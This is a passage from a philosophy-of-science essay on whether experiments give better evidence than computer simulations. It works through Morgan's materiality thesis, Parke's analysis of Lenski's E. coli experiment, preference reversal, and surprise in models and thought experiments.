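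Parker suggests repairing the argument by saying that experimenters *aim* for relevant material similarity and simulators for relevant formal similarity. Winsberg rejects this because he thinks the idea of formal similarity is confused. Morgan could make a simpler repair. She could define experiments differently, for example as interventions on people, organisms and materials, and say that they support stronger inferences whenever the materials match. She would then have to admit that an experiment without this match has no special advantage.

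Durán complains that Guala's definitions leave some research in neither category. His main example is Becquerel's discovery that light can produce an electrical effect in a cell of metal and dilute acid, long before Einstein explained such effects. Durán thinks Guala can't call this research an experiment, because the cell isn't made of the same material as the phenomenon, and can't call it a simulation, because Becquerel had no theory to build on. But the cell was an instance of the effect, not a stand-in for it, so Guala could call the research an experiment.

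### The weather and the human subject

The more serious objection is to the second premise of Morgan's argument. Parker holds that what matters is whether object and target are alike in the *relevant* respects, material or formal. Roush says that Parker and Winsberg give examples in which a simulation is better than any feasible experiment, even though the experiment would use materials much closer to the target's. The experiments they mention are physical models of the weather and of black holes, made of the same stuff as their targets.

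Suppose someone in Chicago wants to know whether it will rain tomorrow. A tank of moist air contains the same gases and water vapour as the sky over the city, but tomorrow's rain depends on what the atmosphere is doing today for hundreds of miles around, which nobody can reproduce in a tank. Although a computer program contains no air, forecasters can start it from today's measurements and calculate temperature, pressure, humidity and wind at thousands of points. The tank may still be better for studying how droplets form. Which one to trust depends on the question, and on details such as how well the tank reproduces outdoor conditions and how crude the program's approximations are.

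Roush's reply about experiments that nobody can carry out also applies here, since a full-sized copy of the atmosphere might well outperform the program. But such a copy would match the real atmosphere in size, motion and starting conditions as well as material, so its success wouldn't show that the material was responsible.

A better reply for Morgan is that she is writing about economics, where modellers have no theory comparable to the theory of fluids. Parke observes that her examples and Guala's come from economics and psychology, which study human beings. This helps their case considerably, because Parke suggests measuring material likeness by how finely we have to classify things before the object studied and its target fall into different classes. A sample of uranium matches uranium in general at the finest level that chemists use for elements. A mouse matches a human only as a fellow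 mammal, and a plastic mouse is a still poorer match. A student in an experiment belongs to the same species as any shopper or trader, and brings habits and emotions that no economist knows how to include in a model.

Even so, the match covers only part of what economists study. People in a laboratory are very close to the target when economists study how individuals choose between gambles. But a housing market also includes banks, leases and planning laws, and a roomful of students contains none of these. In the test of Varian's model of shop sales, students set the prices and a computer played the customers. The students shared their human nature with real shopkeepers, but not their experience or their weekly rivals. The computer shared nothing material with real customers, so that half of the market was a simulation. Guala accepts that such hybrids exist. In these cases, the materiality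 thesis can support, at most, the conclusions that depend on the human half.

### Why should unknown properties be alike?

Even when the object and the target are made of exactly the same material, experimenters can't take it for granted that the two are alike in other ways. They are interested in properties they haven't yet observed in the target, and they need a reason to expect these to match the object's. Roush's simplest example is rubber, which manufacturers can make into a tyre or a ball. The two behave differently, so someone who has studied only the ball can't assume that a tyre will behave like it.

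Sharing more properties doesn't by itself make one material a better guide to another. Green jadeite and green nephrite, two stones both called jade, look and feel more like each other than either does like lavender jadeite. But weighing the lavender stone gives a better estimate of green jadeite's density than weighing the nephrite does. Only some similarities are a good guide to further ones, and calling two things the "same stuff" doesn't specify which.

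Researchers who use one physical system to study another have to work out as they go which features of the stand-in are *projectible*, meaning that we can expect them to carry over to the target. Mattingly and Warwick (2009), in *Projectible predicates in analogue and simulated systems*, argue that researchers do this by combining theory and experiment. They recommend similar experimental work for large simulations of complex systems, where theory is usually too unwieldy to help. If they are right, shared material may suggest that a feature will carry over, but researchers still have to justify that expectation.

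Guala's second premise moves from "the same material" to "the same causes" without addressing this problem. That inference is safe for a chemist with two samples of pure gold, because chemists have a great deal of evidence that samples of an element behave alike. It is less safe with people. A student and a commodity broker are both human, which is a good reason to expect coffee to keep them both awake, but a much weaker reason to expect them to bid the same way when prices rise. Morgan's appeal to shared materials doesn't explain why they would.

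## Parke's argument from one experiment with two targets

Parke's main case against the materiality thesis uses one set of laboratory bacteria and no computer. Biologists have drawn conclusions from these bacteria about two different parts of nature. One conclusion seems to depend partly on what the bacteria are made of, and the other hardly at all.

### Twelve flasks

The biologist Richard Lenski began the experiment in February 1988 with twelve populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*, all descended from a single cell. The populations were genetically identical except that six had a marker mutation, which changes the colour of their colonies on a test plate but doesn't affect growth in the flasks. Every day someone moves 1% of each population into fresh sugar solution, where the bacteria multiply a hundredfold before the next transfer. That takes about 6.6 doublings (log₂ 100),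 or six to seven generations a day. The cells that grow best in the flask leave the most descendants, without anyone picking out particular traits as a breeder would.

The researchers also freeze samples every 500 generations. They can revive an ancestor years later and grow it in the same flask as its descendants to see which outcompetes the other, using the colour marker to tell them apart. According to lecture slides by the biologist Paul Sniegowski (2017), the average gain in fitness was 37% after 2,000 generations and 70% after 20,000.

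Lenski, in *Revisiting the Design of the Long-Term Evolution Experiment with Escherichia coli*, writes that he designed the experiment to explore open-ended questions about how evolution proceeds and whether it repeats itself. The experiment is still running. After three years in Texas, it returned to Michigan State University, where, according to The Long-Term Evolution Experiment's *LTEE Updates* (2025), researchers restarted it on 10 September 2025 at 82,000 generations. They froze the 82,500-generation samples that November. At the usual pace without interruptions, the bacteria should reach about 85,000 generations by December 2026.

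### From the flasks to wild bacteria

Within 10,000 generations, three of the twelve populations had evolved mutation rates about a hundred times higher than before. Sniegowski dates these changes to generations 2,500, 3,000 and 8,500, and mentions several others later on. The increases were unexpected. Most new mutations are harmful, so one might expect the mutation rate to stay the same or fall in a well-adapted population whose surroundings never change.

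In 1997, Sniegowski and colleagues explained the rise by *hitchhiking*. Sometimes a mutation damages the machinery that corrects copying errors in DNA. A cell with this damage passes on more errors, most of them bad, but occasionally one of its descendants gets a beneficial mutation. These bacteria reproduce without exchanging genes, so that descendant's offspring inherit the faulty repair along with the beneficial mutation, and both become common.

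Hitchhiking has also happened more recently in the flasks. In one population with faulty DNA repair, a lab manager found a single red colony among about a hundred white ones at generation 80,000. Fewer than 800 generations later, all 54 colonies on the plate were red. The Long-Term Evolution Experiment explains that the colour mutation has no effect on growth in the flasks, so it must have spread along with some other mutation that helped.

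Sniegowski's group then suggested that hitchhiking might also explain why some disease-causing *E. coli* and *Salmonella* outside the laboratory have high mutation rates. The experiment is better suited to supporting this claim about a possible cause than to estimating how often such rates evolve. They evolved in three of the twelve populations, or 25%, but with so few populations a 95% confidence interval runs from about 5% to 57%.

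### From the flasks to fossils

In 1996 Santiago Elena, Vaughn Cooper and Lenski used the same populations to draw a conclusion about fossils. They had found that average cell size rose in steps. In one population it stayed level for 300 generations, rose by over 25% in the next 100, and stayed level for another 300 before jumping again.

Their explanation was that beneficial mutations are rare but spread quickly once they take hold. Suppose mutant cells have a growth advantage of s per generation. The ratio of mutants to other cells then grows in proportion to eˢᵗ, where t is the number of generations. For mutants to go from 1% of the population to 99%, this ratio has to rise from 1/99 to 99, which takes

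t = (2 ln 99) / s.

With an advantage of 10%, that is about 92 generations. If the mutants are also larger, the average size will barely change while they are rare, climb for about a hundred generations, and then level off until the next such mutation.

Elena and colleagues suggested that the same process might explain some sudden changes in the fossil record. In 1972 the palaeontologists Niles Eldredge and Stephen Jay Gould had proposed that species typically stay much the same for long periods and then change quickly, which they called *punctuated equilibrium*. Elena's group used the more cautious phrase "punctuated evolution". They acknowledged that their bacteria were asexual, but argued that this would make no difference if the population had used up its existing variation in fitness and new beneficial mutations were rare enough to occur one at a time.

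It is hard to tell from fossils whether this happened. In *Tempo and Mode in Evolution* (1995), Lenski and Michael Travisano argue that even with a nearly perfect fossil bed covering thousands of generations, it would be very hard to tell selection from chance or migration. In the flasks, researchers can exclude migration and keep the surroundings constant, so the experiment gives them information about causes that no fossil could.

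It is much less certain whether those causes also explain the fossils. In Scientific American's *Score One for Punk Eek*, Eldredge himself objects that punctuated equilibrium was about multicellular animals that reproduce sexually. Other critics thought the steps appeared only because the researchers sampled the bacteria so often, every 15 days. This is a serious problem for the inference to fossils, because a layer of rock that mixes the remains of several thousand generations would turn pauses of 300 generations into a smooth rise. For the same causes to produce steps in the fossils, the waits between mutations would have to be far longer in nature than in the flasks.

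Mauger (2025), in *'Evolution under a microscope' going strong at MSU*, reports that Lenski's group had assumed each beneficial mutation would drive its competitors extinct, but often found several branches coexisting in the flasks for long periods. Biologists also still dispute the original theory of punctuated equilibrium. Jerry Coyne (2021), in *Punctuated equilibrium is dead; long live the Modern Synthesis*, calls it "effectively dead" as a general proposition if it includes the mechanisms that Eldredge and Gould proposed.

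### Matching the material

Parke uses the two inferences to test the idea that an inference is better supported when the object and target are more alike materially. She needs a scale of likeness because all living things consist largely of the same six elements, so almost any biology experiment would otherwise count as a perfect match. Her scale runs from identity of object and target, through the same narrow kind (uranium and uranium) and related kinds (mice and humans), down to mere likeness (a plastic mouse and a real one).

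The inference about mutation rates is easy to place on this scale, because laboratory *E. coli* belong to the same species as wild *E. coli* and are closely related to *Salmonella*. The inference about fossils is much harder to place, because Elena's group defined its target as any population that had left a record of sudden change, lived in a constant environment and had rare beneficial mutations, rather than as a species or a family. Such a population could have consisted of snails or ferns, so all we know about its material is that it was once alive.

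The flasks are the same in both cases, so whether an experiment materially matches its target depends on which target the researcher has in mind. Parke also asks what would have to be true for each inference to succeed. Wild bacteria are closely related to the ones in the flasks, which is a reason to expect the same mechanism in both. For the fossil populations, the researchers relied on similar conditions and evolutionary processes, and gave no reason based on what the organisms were made of.

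To vary her example, suppose wild *E. coli* live in the gut of an animal whose diet changes every week, so that different mutations keep becoming useful. They match the laboratory bacteria very closely in material, but nobody should expect their size to rise in steps for the reason Elena's group gave. A population of snails that met the group's two conditions would be a better target, even though snails are materially much less like the laboratory bacteria.

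Parke concludes that calling a study an experiment doesn't tell us what supports its conclusion, or how well. She considers three ways to classify the two studies of Lenski's bacteria. Both might be experiments, because they use living organisms in a laboratory. The fossil study might instead be a simulation in the broad sense, because the bacteria represent something very different from themselves. Or both might be simulations, because *E. coli* is a model organism. Mauger quotes Lenski calling the experiment "a model system of evolution". Parke thinks one could argue for each answer, but none would help us judge the two inferences.

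### Does the example refute the materiality thesis?

The contrast between the two inferences is less sharp than it appears, because the inference to wild bacteria also depends on how they reproduce. Hitchhiking requires genes to stay together. The strain in the flasks can't swap genes with other cells, but many bacteria can, and a wild strain that did so often might separate a beneficial mutation from the faulty repair. Belonging to the same species is therefore not enough to justify the inference. Parke allows for this when she writes that the inference relies "at least in part" on material. If anything, this point helps her argument, since even her best example of a material match needs other support.

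A defender of Morgan could reply that the example fits the materiality thesis rather well. The inference to wild bacteria looks fairly strong and the inference to fossils looks weak, as the thesis predicts. Parke can't rule this out, because she declines to assess whether either inference is valid. Eldredge's objection that bacteria are the wrong kind of organism also seems to support the reply.

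But his complaint matters only if sex or having many cells changes how a population evolves. Elena's group had given a reason to think that sex sometimes makes no difference, and a critic should answer that reason directly. Material likeness is still useful when researchers don't know which differences matter, because a close relative of the target differs from it in fewer ways. Morgan can keep this part of her argument, though it makes material one consideration among several.

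Guala could instead say that the study of the flasks is an experiment with respect to wild bacteria and a simulation with respect to fossils. That would be consistent, but we would have to work out which similarities support an inference before we could call the study an experiment. Since the label would depend on our judgement of the inference, we could not use it as a reason for that judgement.

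Parke chose this field because it blurs the line between experiment and simulation, but it can still be used to test the general claim that a material match is part of what makes something an experiment, since a single exception is enough to refute it. The same thing also happens in more ordinary research. An economist could use Smith's auctions to study how people form expectations about prices, or to study how a rule for calling out bids affects trade. In both cases it matters that the traders are human, but the second conclusion also depends heavily on whether real markets use a similar rule.

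Still, the example doesn't refute the claim that experiments usually give better support than simulations. To test that claim, Parke would have to compare an experiment with a simulation of the same thing, and this example includes only Lenski's experiment. She draws the comparison from chemistry and from a different question about mutation.

### Swapping an atom

Parke thinks a calculation serves as well as an experiment in the case of the swapped atom, which comes from a 2011 study by Elizabeth Denning and Alexander MacKerell. They used quantum mechanics to calculate how the backbone of DNA would change if arsenic replaced phosphorus. The question was topical because researchers had reported that a bacterium from an arsenic-rich lake in California could make this substitution, and many chemists doubted it.

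Other chemists made similar calculations. Mládek, Šponer and colleagues (2011), in *On the geometry and electronic structure of the As-DNA backbone*, found the two backbones very similar in shape. *Computerized Modeling of Adenosine Triphosphate, Adenosine Triarsenate and Adenosine Trivanadate* also reports that the corresponding phosphorus and arsenic chains agree closely, except for the angle at the oxygen atom that links two units. Calculations that share the same theory do not independently confirm each other. Confidence in the result comes mainly from the theory's success with other molecules.

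That confidence doesn't extend to every question about the same molecule. Critics of the original report said that the arsenic compounds would be unstable in water. According to Chemistry World, Jiande Gu, Jerzy Leszczynski and colleagues calculated that the way DNA's bases stack could make arsenic DNA more resistant to water than existing models suggested, though still less stable than normal DNA. The answer changed when the researchers included more of the molecule. And someone had to analyse the bacterium in the lake to find out whether it had really put arsenic into its DNA, because no calculation of bond angles could settle that.

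### When control matters more than realism

In Keller's study of high mutation rates, Parke thinks that control mattered more than realism. The simplest model of a balance between mutation and selection makes it easier to see why. Suppose each offspring gets U new harmful mutations on average, scattered at random, and no helpful ones. The chance that it gets none is then e⁻ᵁ. Let W be the fitness of the fittest type and w̄ the average fitness of the population. In each generation, the fittest type's share of the population is multiplied by

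(W / w̄) × e⁻ᵁ.

Once the population reaches equilibrium, this share stays constant, so the expression must equal 1, and so w̄ = We⁻ᵁ. If U is 1, for example, average fitness is about 37% of the fitness of the fittest type.

If the average is higher or lower than this, a beneficial mutation may have produced a new fittest type and raised W, or a small population may have lost its fittest type by chance. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher has to know which type is fittest and how fit it is. In a large flask of microbes, that type may be only a small fraction of the cells and would be extremely hard to find and measure. In a program, the researcher can read off the genes and fitness of every organism.

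Keller's group had this kind of access to their simulated organisms. They most liked that many different biological properties could evolve in their model.

A more recent study of drug resistance illustrates how much information experimenters can lose. *Reversion is most likely under high mutation supply when compensatory mutations do not fully restore fitness costs* points out that researchers can run a simulation hundreds or thousands of times and determine the exact genetic make-up of each population, whereas in the laboratory they often have only a few populations and can sequence only a few cells from each. To see what an experimenter might find, the team simulated 10 populations for 100 generations and sampled 10 cells from each. The outcomes varied between repeat runs with the same settings, so an experimenter with so small a sample could easily mistake chance for a pattern.

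Better instruments would remove some of this advantage. If sequencing every cell in a flask became cheap, experimenters would no longer have to guess from small samples. But a programmer can also forbid all beneficial mutations, run the population again and see whether the discrepancy disappears, which experimenters can't do with living bacteria without changing much else.

### What decides a case

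Parke doesn't offer a full account of how to judge whether an object is a good guide to its target. She does name several things that should affect the choice between an experiment and a simulation:

- **Existing knowledge.** If researchers know little about the target, a physical sample or something close to it is often the best place to start. If they know enough, they can build a reliable simulation.
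- **Feasibility.** Nobody can experiment on a close physical copy of the climate, and some physics at the scale of nanometres raises similar problems.
- **Realism or control.** Some questions require an object that is true to life, and others require one whose features the researcher can set and measure.
- **The likeness that matters.** To learn how mutations arise at the molecular level in *E. coli* in a particular environment, a researcher probably needs real *E. coli*. To learn how evolutionary processes interact, the researcher may not.

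These conditions give readers a starting point for deciding whether to believe a study, which "it depends on context" alone may not. An experiment is preferable when the target is poorly understood and something close to it is available. Researchers can also use the conditions to divide up a larger problem. For example, social scientists don't know enough about how families choose a home to write a realistic rule for it, so they should study people first. Once they have a rule, a program is a good way to find out what happens when thousands of households follow it.

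The conditions are less helpful when they conflict. If scientists know little about a system and can't experiment on it, they may have to simulate it, but that is no reason to trust the result. Parke says experiments have no privilege where a physical stand-in is unfeasible. This is true if the choice is between methods people can use, but it doesn't show that the simulation is any good. Researchers may also overestimate how much they know. Anyone who had tried the simple models of mutation and selection only where they work would have thought them adequate.

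Parke's argument is also compatible with some suspicion of simulations. In a field with weak theory, someone who knows only that a result came from a simulation can reasonably start out with less confidence in it. Parke objects to treating that initial judgment as final, since examining the model and the question might reverse it.

Parke's evidence that simulations are sometimes the better source of knowledge is weaker than her evidence that experiments are not always better. In the bond angle case, a simulation does as well as an experiment, and in the climate case it may be the only option. She presents only Keller's study as a case where a simulation does better, and she argues for this from the difficulty of the laboratory work, without comparing the results of both methods on the same question. Roush would add that an experiment free of those practical difficulties might have done better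 still. This doesn't damage Parke's main conclusion, because one case where the two methods do equally well is enough to show that experiments are not always superior. A stronger test of whether a simulation can be better would use a question that researchers had tried to answer both ways before learning the answer independently.

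## Whether only experiments can surprise us

Morgan's second argument for experiments is that a model can surprise an economist, but only an experiment can also *confound* one, by producing a result that is "both surprising and unexplainable within the given realm of theory".

Her reason is that economists build their own models. They often can't foresee what a model will do, and finding out is usually why they work with it. But its results follow from their own assumptions, so they can explain even an unexpected result by tracing it back to those assumptions. People in a laboratory bring habits and ways of thinking that the experimenter didn't give them. If the experiment's rules leave them some freedom, they may behave in ways that no existing theory accounts for.

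One of her examples is a classroom market that the economist Edward Chamberlin ran in 1948. He gave each student a card with the highest price they could pay or the lowest they could accept, and let them bargain in pairs. The students made more trades than the theory of supply and demand predicted, at a lower average price. Chamberlin came to doubt that markets even tend towards equilibrium. If his rules had forced everyone to trade at the predicted price, he would have learnt nothing about whether the theory was true.

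A single odd result doesn't establish a new phenomenon. According to *Experiments versus models*, experimenters first suspect that their own design produced the result, and they try to make the result go away. If it still appears after many repetitions and changes of design, they try to explain it instead. Morgan mentions preference reversal as an example, and it is a good test of her argument.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

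The psychologists Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, offered students pairs of bets such as these:

- **P bet:** a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1.
- **$ bet:** a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

On average the two bets pay almost the same, $3.95 and $3.94. The students first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each. Many who had chosen the P bet set a higher price on the $ bet.

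Expected utility theory, the standard economic account of risky choice, rules this out. According to the theory, people choose the bet with the higher expected utility, EU. If u(s) is the utility of receiving s dollars for certain, the lowest acceptable price for a bet X satisfies

u(s) = EU(X).

Since u rises with money, the bet with the higher expected utility must also have the higher selling price. Someone who chooses the P bet should therefore ask more for it.

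Lichtenstein and Slovic ran three experiments. The percentages below follow from the proportions they report.

| Subjects | Payment and type of price | Of P bets chosen, share where the $ bet got the higher price | Of $ bets chosen, share where the P bet got the higher price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 173 students | Imaginary bets, selling prices | 83% | 6% |
| 66 students | Imaginary bets, buying prices | 51% | 27% |
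| 14 students | Real winnings, selling prices | 56% | 11% |

In the first experiment, 127 of the 173 students (73%) reversed every time they chose a P bet. Carelessness is an obvious explanation, and Lichtenstein and Slovic tested it. Suppose a student truly prefers the P bet with probability p, and slips at one fixed rate when choosing and at another when pricing. Let a be the share of cases in which the student favours the P bet both times, d the share in which the student favours the $ bet both times, b the share with a P choice but a higher price for the $ bet, and c the share with the opposite reversal. Then

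p(1 − p) = (ad − bc) / ((a + d) − (b + c)).

In the first experiment, the right-hand side is about 0.29. No value of p fits, because p(1 − p) cannot exceed 0.25. The closest is p = ½, which would make the two kinds of reversal equally common, but their actual shares were 42.5% and 3.1%.

The third experiment made carelessness even less likely. The students chose and priced each bet three times, and only the last answers counted. To encourage honest prices, the experimenter spun a roulette wheel to get a random offer for each bet. The student received the offer if it was at least as high as their price, and otherwise played the bet. Students had no reason to misstate the lowest price they would accept, because doing so couldn't raise the offer and could make them miss a good sale or accept a bad one.

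Lichtenstein and Slovic then interviewed 11 of the 14 students and urged them to remove the inconsistencies. Six did so after a little persuasion. Three changed their answers only after the experimenter explained how he could exploit them. Suppose a student values the $ bet at $6 and the P bet at $4 but prefers to play the P bet. The experimenter sells the student the $ bet for $6, swaps it for the P bet, then buys the P bet back for $4. He now has both bets back and has gained $2. The last two students still refused to change anything.

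Economists had reason to doubt that students in a psychology experiment could tell them much about markets. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), David Grether and Charles Plott reported experiments "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". If reversals happened because subjects had too little at stake, for example, paying subjects properly should have made reversals rarer. Grether and Plott found that it made them more common, although economists have since questioned the usual way of measuring this. According to Collins and James (2015), preference reversal persisted despite Grether and Plott's changes of method, and James Cox and Grether did not manage to make it less common until 1996. In some later experiments with repetition and feedback, the two kinds of reversal became about equally common, so the imbalance between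 them doesn't appear under all conditions.

Psychologists had also looked for preference reversals outside the university. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic found them among patrons of a Las Vegas casino, even for bets that lose money on average.

### Who was confounded?

Preference reversal supports Morgan in one important way. Suppose an economist in 1970 had written a program in which every agent chooses and prices bets by expected utility. The program could have run a million times without producing the lopsided pattern, because its agents, unlike real students, had no other way of evaluating a bet.

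But Lichtenstein and Slovic were not confounded, because they had predicted the result. In 1968 they had found that people's choices depend mainly on the chances of winning and losing, while their bids depend mainly on the sums of money. They designed the pairs of bets to show this difference. In their explanation, someone pricing a bet starts from the amount to win and adjusts it downwards, usually by too little. This hardly matters for a P bet, which is almost certain to pay, but it leaves the price of a $ bet much too high. Someone choosing between two bets has no such starting point.

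Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The causes of preference reversal*, similarly argued that people give payoffs more weight when pricing bets than when choosing between them, because prices and payoffs are both sums of money. A programmer could now write this into a simulation and reproduce the reversals. So whether a result confounds people depends on which theories they accept. Economists could not explain the reversals with their theory of choice, but psychologists could explain them with their account of how people process information.

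Morgan can accept this. The psychologists' account came from watching people bid and choose, and a programmer who hadn't done so would have had little reason to give agents two different ways of evaluating the same bet. She argues that the people in an experiment can reveal a mistake in a theory even when everyone designing the study believes it. Grether and Plott, for example, were hoping for the opposite of what they found.

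### Parke on the sources of surprise

Parke thinks Morgan's distinction between surprise and confoundment is about researchers' states of mind. Surprised researchers keep their theories, whereas confounded researchers question them. She argues that if this distinction separated experiments from simulations, the same study could be an experiment for one researcher and a simulation for another.

Morgan doesn't need to define an experiment in this way, since she already separates the two methods by their materials. But Parke goes on to draw a useful distinction between two things in an object of study that could surprise us: *unexpected behaviour*, which appears as the study goes on, and *hidden mechanisms*, which were in the object all along.

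Experiments often produce unexpected behaviour. In 2007, physicists were colliding atoms to make magnesium-40, a very heavy form of magnesium. They succeeded, but in the debris they also found aluminium-42, which nobody had thought could exist. The high mutation rates in Lenski's flasks were unexpected too.

Simulations can do the same. Avida is a program in which "digital organisms", small pieces of code that copy themselves, compete for computing resources. Charles Ofria and colleagues wanted to study a population that would pick up harmful and neutral mutations without adapting. They ran a copy of each new mutant in a separate test environment to measure its fitness, and killed the mutant if the mutation was beneficial. This should have stopped adaptation, but the population kept adapting. The organisms had evolved to respond to the test environment's inputs by performing worse, so the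 test missed mutants that did better in the main population.

The Avida result refutes the extreme view that programmers can't be surprised by their own programs. Programmers may not have written all the code, and large climate models are often built by teams in which no single person understands everything. Even someone who knows every rule may not know what the rules will produce, which is why people run the program. But the result isn't a clear case of confoundment, because ordinary natural selection explained the trick once the researchers had found it. They were killing the mutants that did well in the test, so those that did badly there were more likely to survive.

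Parke's example of a hidden mechanism in an experiment is Barbara McClintock's work on maize. McClintock wanted to know what gave the plants their mottled patterns, and discovered that a gene involved in the mottling also made chromosomes break. By studying the breaks, she found that some genes can move from one place on a chromosome to another, whereas biologists had believed that genes stayed in place. She won a Nobel Prize for this work in 1983.

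Parke's simulation example is Sugarscape, Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell's model of an artificial society. Its agents live on a grid whose cells contain different amounts of sugar. At each step they look around their neighbourhood for the nearest cell with the most sugar, move there and use up some of their sugar. These rules produce migrations, limits on population size, and distributions of wealth that look like those of real societies. Epstein says the patterns are familiar, and the surprise is "the generative sufficiency of the simple local rules". Parke concludes that the model contained a sort of hidden mechanism at the level of the whole population.

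The comparison with maize is weaker than she suggests. McClintock discovered a cause that was missing from everybody's account of the chromosome. In Sugarscape, the program already contained every cause, but nobody knew what those causes would produce together. Finding that out was a real discovery, but it couldn't have shown that a cause was missing from the program.

Parke concedes that studies of material systems are arguably much better at uncovering hidden mechanisms at the level of atoms, molecules or individuals. She says this is consistent with her main conclusion, because being better at producing one kind of surprise doesn't make a method better overall. But in economics this is a large concession. Preference reversal comes from how individuals evaluate a bet, so it is the kind of surprise that she allows experiments may be better at producing.

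### Surprise without new observations

In *The Argument from Surprise*, Currie (2017) tries to explain what makes a surprise productive without relying on psychology alone. On Currie's account, an investigation can be productively surprising if its results can conflict with what researchers have reason to expect, and if those expectations bear on a wide set of subjects. The discovery that genes can move, for example, affected how biologists thought about heredity in general, whereas a typing error may astonish the programmer who finds it but has little bearing on other subjects.

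Currie identifies two sources of productive surprise. One is contact between theoretical ideas and new observations, which people usually associate with experiments. The other, usually associated with simulations, is spelling out different parts of what we already know and combining them. One of Currie's examples is a simulation of how sauropods, the long-necked dinosaurs, walked. Its unexpected result led the researchers to reconsider how they had been trying to explain the animals' movement.

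French and Murphy (2021), in *The Value of Surprise in Science*, extend the argument to thought experiments and mathematical derivations, which require no computer and often very few steps. The best-known example is Galileo's thought experiment about falling bodies. If, as Aristotle held, a body's speed of fall is proportional to its weight, then a stone of weight 8 falls at speed 8 and a stone of weight 4 at speed 4. Tied together, the stones weigh 12, so they should fall at speed 12. But the slower stone should also hold the faster one back, so the pair should fall at a speed between 4 and 8, which contradicts the first result.

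Philosophers disagree about how Galileo's thought experiment works. James Robert Brown thinks that it is one of a few thought experiments that give us direct insight into the laws of nature. John Norton thinks that thought experiments are ordinary arguments, and that Galileo's only exposes a contradiction already present in Aristotle's theory. Tamar Gendler points out that a follower of Aristotle could avoid the contradiction by treating the tied stones as a single body, which has no slower part to hold it back. French and Murphy argue that on any of these views, Galileo's argument challenged an established theory and prompted a new one without any new observations.

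Their other example is Einstein's derivation of E = mc² in 1905. He imagined a body that gives off two equal pulses of light in opposite directions, with total energy L. To an observer moving past at speed v, relativity makes the energy of the light larger, namely L / √(1 − v²/c²). The body must therefore lose kinetic energy equal to the difference,

L (1 / √(1 − v²/c²) − 1) ≈ ½ (L / c²) v²,

where the approximation holds at low speeds. The body's speed hasn't changed, and kinetic energy at low speeds is ½mv², so its mass must have fallen by L/c². Physicists have since found fault with the derivation, but it was short and seemed simple. The physicist Lise Meitner heard Einstein present the result in 1909 and remembered it more than fifty years later as "overwhelmingly new and surprising".

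French and Murphy say that whether this is confoundment depends on what we take the "given realm of theory" to be. Special relativity explains the equation, because Einstein derived it from that theory. The earlier electromagnetic theories did not explain it, although physicists working with them had already found a link between mass and energy in special cases.

They are right that Morgan's definition leaves this open, but the same flexibility weakens their example. If we may choose an older theory as the standard, almost any important theoretical advance will count as confounding. Morgan's claim is more interesting if the standard is everything the researcher put into the study. By that standard, Einstein's derivation can surprise but not confound, whereas preference reversal can do both.

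### Deducible and known

Wittgenstein thought that surprise was out of place in mathematics. He said that someone who is surprised by a proof hasn't understood it yet. If he was right, a simulation can surprise us only because we are too slow to see what follows from our own assumptions.

French and Murphy answer that Einstein's paper was only three pages long, so its length can't explain why people found the result surprising. A simpler answer is that people can learn something from a proof even if their surprise disappears once they understand it. Before 1905 nobody knew that a body loses mass when it gives off light, whether or not this followed from principles Einstein had already published. Similarly, a programmer who can explain a result after running the program may not have known it before. So Morgan's point that we can always trace a model's results back to the model is no reason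 to think models teach us little.

An experiment can confound us in a way that a model can't. Claus Beisbart, who defends Morgan, gives the example of Albert Michelson and Edward Morley's 1887 experiment, which looked for the Earth's motion through the ether, the invisible medium in which physicists believed light travelled. The experiment failed to find the expected motion. Beisbart argues that a simulation couldn't have confounded physicists in this way, because the programmer would have had to build in an assumption about the Earth's speed relative to the ether.

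Whether we learn about the world from a surprising simulation, or only about the simulation, depends on where its assumptions came from. Einstein started from principles he already had reason to believe about the actual world, so his conclusion was also about the actual world, and was as credible as the principles and the reasoning. Epstein and Axtell, however, invented their agents. Their model, Sugarscape, can still correct the belief that unequal wealth could arise only from complicated institutions, and Schelling's checkerboard can correct the belief that only strong prejudice could divide a city. But we can't learn from either model what causes inequality or segregation in any actual place.

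Sometimes a simulation's result conflicts with beliefs that researchers hold more firmly than the simulation's assumptions. They then have to decide whether the code contains a mistake, an assumption is false, or their beliefs are wrong. Checking the code will settle only the first question. They will often need new observations to decide between the other two, though they might not have known what to look for without the simulation.

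### Surprise and justification

Surprising results are most useful when researchers are exploring and don't yet have a precise hypothesis. French and Murphy suggest that a surprising consequence can be a sign that a theory will lead to further discoveries. Thirty years after the lecture that had surprised her, for example, Meitner and Otto Frisch used Einstein's equation to explain nuclear fission. French and Murphy also cite Sophie Ritson's study of physicists at the Large Hadron Collider, who especially value results that don't fit existing knowledge because these help them decide where to look next.

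Parke notes that researchers testing a definite hypothesis use controls partly to remove sources of surprise. An unexpected result may only mean that a sample was dirty or a program had a bug, so surprise is a reason to investigate but not evidence that the result is correct. The reasons to believe in preference reversal would be just as strong if everyone had expected it: the pattern was too lopsided to come from simple carelessness, it occurred with real money and among casino gamblers, and economists who hoped to get rid of it failed.

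Parke therefore seems right that surprise gives experiments no general advantage in justifying conclusions. But this objection doesn't affect another of Morgan's points, that an experiment can neither confirm nor refute a theory if its subjects have no chance to behave unexpectedly. The result must have been able to go against the theory, even if it did not and nobody was surprised. A simulation whose agents are programmed to maximise expected utility is no evidence that people do so, because the agents could not have done anything else.

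A simulation can still fairly test a claim about what follows from certain assumptions. If someone says that segregation requires strong prejudice, a program with mildly biased agents could prove them wrong. To test a claim about how people behave, researchers need to observe people, in a laboratory or elsewhere, and leave them free to act in ways the theory rules out. Some studies only partly meet this condition. In the laboratory test of Varian's model of shop sales, for example, only the sellers were human.

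## The other-things-equal case for experiment

A programmer who doesn't know how people choose between bets can't find out by running a program, because the program needs a rule for choosing before it can run. Roush uses cases like this to build a general argument for experiments. She rejects the materiality thesis, as Parke and Winsberg do, but thinks experiments are still superior to simulations in a fair comparison.

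### A fair comparison

Roush imagines an experimenter and a simulator trying to answer the same definite question about the actual world, such as what path a particular hurricane will take. Both start with the same background knowledge and are equally skilled. The simulator has all the computing power she needs, and the experimenter has the best materials and instruments.

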